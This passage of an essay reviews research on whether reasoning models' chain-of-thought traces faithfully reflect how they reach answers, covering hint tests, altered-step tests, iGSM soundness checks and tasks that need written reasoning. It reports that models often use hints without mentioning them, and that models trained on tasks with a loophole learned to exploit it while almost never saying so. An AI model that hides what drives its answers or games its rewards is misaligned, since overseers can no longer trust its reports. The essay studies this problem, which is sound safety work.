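One way to test that assumption is to plant a cause, as in the stockings experiment, and look for it in the trace. Turpin and colleagues did this in an early study from 2023, using models that are now long out of date. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, and the feature changed the models' answers, but the traces didn't mention it.

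In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions for models trained to write long reasoning traces. When it used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Suppose the clinic question came with the remark "My doctor says it's Clinic A". A model might switch to Clinic A and write a calculation in support without mentioning the doctor. But with only two clinics, it might also have landed on A by chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter design to avoid this. The hints always point to a wrong answer, the questions have no answer options, and only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint count:

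*hint score = switches to the hinted answer that the trace attributes to the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer*

If a model gets 200 questions right, changes its answer on 40 of them after a hint, and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 traces, it scores 25%. The 160 questions on which it kept its answer don't count. A model that almost never follows a hint is therefore scored on very few cases.

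The results also depend on what counts as admitting a hint. *CRoS* uses a model grader to decide this. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one model grader classified 69.7% of the traces as faithful, while a method that began with keyword matching classified 82.6% as faithful. The two differed by 43 percentage points on hints that invite a model to agree with the user. The ranking of the models stayed stable, so the test is better for comparing models than for measuring how faithful any of them is. The higher figures don't show progress since 2025, because the models, hints and graders all changed.

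Readers who see only the final answer learn even less about how it was reached. Both *Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models often acknowledged a hint in the trace but left it out of the answer. They rarely acknowledged it only in the answer. A developer who shows graders only the answer removes most of the evidence that a hint influenced it.

### Altering a step

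A hint test detects omissions from a reasoning trace. To find out whether the answer depends on what the trace does contain, researchers change the text and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 to measure how much models relied on their traces. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined their measure on other models and questioned whether it captured much beyond accuracy. A model that can answer without writing anything does not need to rely on its trace, whether or not the trace is accurate.

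Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, refined the method. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The altered step might contain a changed number or a confident statement of a wrong answer. The table shows how often Google's Gemma-2-9B, an older and fairly small model, then got the question wrong.

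| Question set | Accuracy on the whole set | Wrong after one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

A false step carried through to the answer more often when the questions were harder for the model. On school mathematics, the model nearly always recovered, usually without mentioning the mistake.

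Jia and Mu first used altered numbers only on the school mathematics, which could explain part of the pattern, so they then tested the missing combinations. Worded alterations to the school mathematics led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, and altered numbers in the puzzle set's multi-step arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of alteration. But the type mattered a great deal on the multi-step arithmetic, where worded alterations carried through to the answer in no more than about 24% of cases.

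They also sorted the recoveries by whether the model ignored or corrected the false step. A model grader classed between 4% and 89% of them as ignoring it, depending on the grader's instructions. Two people checking 500 cases always agreed on which ones had carried the error through, so that part of the result is much firmer.

Jia and Mu go too far in arguing that a trace carries no signal on easy tasks because the model doesn't use its written reasoning. If a model recovers from one false step, its answer didn't depend on that step, but the model may still have used the others, or corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

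### Right answers from unsound traces

Neither test shows whether the trace is a good argument for the answer. Checking that in ordinary prose takes a human or model grader, with all the errors described earlier. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided the need for one by using iGSM, a program that generates school-style mathematics problems and records which quantities each solution needs. An invented problem of the same kind:

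> Each shelf holds 4 boxes. Each van carries 4 crates. The number of pens in each box is 3 more than the number of boxes on each shelf. How many pens are on each shelf?

Each box holds 3 + 4 = 7 pens, so a shelf holds 4 × 7 = 28. (In iGSM, arithmetic is modulo 23, so the answer would be 5.) Suppose a model instead finds the pens per box by adding 3 to the number of crates in a van, which is also 4. The arithmetic and the answer are both correct, but the number of pens in a box doesn't depend on the number of crates in a van.

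The checking program applies four tests. A trace may use only quantities it has already defined, each quantity must come from exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. The van solution fails the second test. A trace that fails any test is unsound in the terms used here, though Puduppully and colleagues call it "invalid".

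They trained small models from scratch on sound traces alone, for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an unsound trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column is a share of the right answers. At 23 operations, 750 of 2,376 right answers came with unsound traces. Just over half of those traces looked fine on their own and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong inputs. None contained an arithmetic error. Most of the rest were too garbled for the program to parse.

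In a second experiment, the models learned from traces that belonged to different problems. They still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, without ever writing a sound trace. This is less surprising given that models trained to answer with no trace got 88%, so the borrowed traces slightly hurt performance. On problems of 15 operations, the models trained on borrowed traces got only 20% right, not far above the 15% they would have got by always answering zero.

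Other models trained on traces in which the first tenth of the sentences were jumbled words and symbols. They matched the normally trained models even on long problems, though every trace failed the check. The later sentences stayed readable, so the result mainly shows that a trace can be partly gibberish and still improve accuracy. With three tenths of the sentences jumbled, accuracy on problems with 15 operations was 75%, compared with 25% with no trace.

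Models trained on iGSM write the shortest possible solutions. Earlier researchers took this as evidence of planning, but the training traces were also as short as possible. When Puduppully and colleagues trained on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, the share of shortest solutions on 15-operation problems fell from 99.9% to 40%. When they changed the question at the end of familiar problems, the normally trained model sometimes still computed quantities that only the original question required. The concise working that had looked like a sign of understanding was partly a habit learned from the training examples.

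They conclude that a right answer and a plausible trace are not enough evidence to trust the trace, especially on problems harder than those in training. They don't claim to have measured faithfulness, since a model could reason well internally and write that reasoning down badly, and they warn against applying their percentages to leading models. The 31.6% may also be higher than the rate for mathematics in general. With only 23 possible values, two quantities often have the same value by coincidence, and multiplying by zero hides any earlier mistake. Norris would have rewritten such questions so that the wrong inputs gave a wrong answer.

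### When a task is too hard to do without writing

Traces may deserve more trust on tasks where the model has to write out its reasoning to make progress. In a LessWrong reply to Chen and colleagues' findings, a reader points out that hints are easy to use because a model can notice and copy them without writing out any reasoning. Chen and colleagues state the same limit on their result.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly suggests thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan than as a story about its reasoning. A scratchpad can leave out some influences on the model as long as it contains enough for a developer to see what the model is doing. METR's experiments suggested that the trace might contain enough.

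In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for why some tasks require a trace. A model produces each token (a word or part of one) in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can do a lot of computation in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and build on it in another pass. They prove that on some tasks, no model of this kind can exceed a certain accuracy, however it was trained, if the content of its trace is replaced with something unrelated.

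In one experiment, models tracked an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. Small models trained for the task were always right, even with 128 rotations. When filler replaced their finished written reasoning, they were right 1.5% to 1.9% of the time, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model, got 62% right with four rotations, but at most 3% when filler replaced its reasoning.

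The same model lost 82 percentage points on problems from the 2024 AIME when filler replaced its traces. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning matters, because a finished trace normally contains the answer, so replacing the trace also removes the answer. When He and colleagues kept the first half of each trace, the model got 33% right, and the answer had already appeared in 38% of those halves. Shuffling the sentences in a finished trace lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and test set, presumably because the model only had to find the sentence containing the answer.

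So on hard tasks the model reaches the answer as it writes, and deleting the writing removes the answer. Jia and Mu's results on difficulty fit this well. But He and colleagues say that their theorems don't require the trace to be faithful or even readable. Puduppully's models show that a trace can be both necessary and unsound. On problems with 23 operations, models trained without traces got 18% right and those trained with traces got 58%. The traces clearly helped, yet nearly a third of those models' right answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

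### Where the comparison with students fails

Norris's students did about as well whether or not they reported their thinking aloud, so their reports described thinking that would have happened anyway. A model's trace is part of its thinking, which makes it more like the rough working in the margin of an exam paper. Such working is good evidence of how someone did a long multiplication, but poor evidence of why they trust a confident speaker. Hint tests examine traces for the second kind of evidence, which may be why traces do so badly on them.

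Training also shapes traces, an influence with no close parallel in a classroom interview. Puduppully and colleagues note that DeepSeek rewarded one of its early reasoning models for right answers and correct formatting, without considering what the trace contained. This favours any text that leads to right answers, whether or not the reasoning in it is sound. It might still favour faithful text, if models that rely more on their writing also reveal more in it. Chen and colleagues found a small effect of this kind, but it soon levelled off. When they trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score, the models learned to use the loophole, and on most of these tasks they almost never mentioned it.

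The last difference helps the evaluator, who can replace one step in a model's trace and have the model continue from there as many times as needed. Nobody can do this with a student, so Norris had to compare groups and could learn only about averages. Someone who doubts step 3 of the clinic trace can replace it with "Clinic A did better, since fewer of its patients failed to recover" and let the model finish a hundred times. If the model usually answers Clinic A, its answer depends on the written step. If it keeps answering Clinic B, something other than that step determines the answer, perhaps the two rates.
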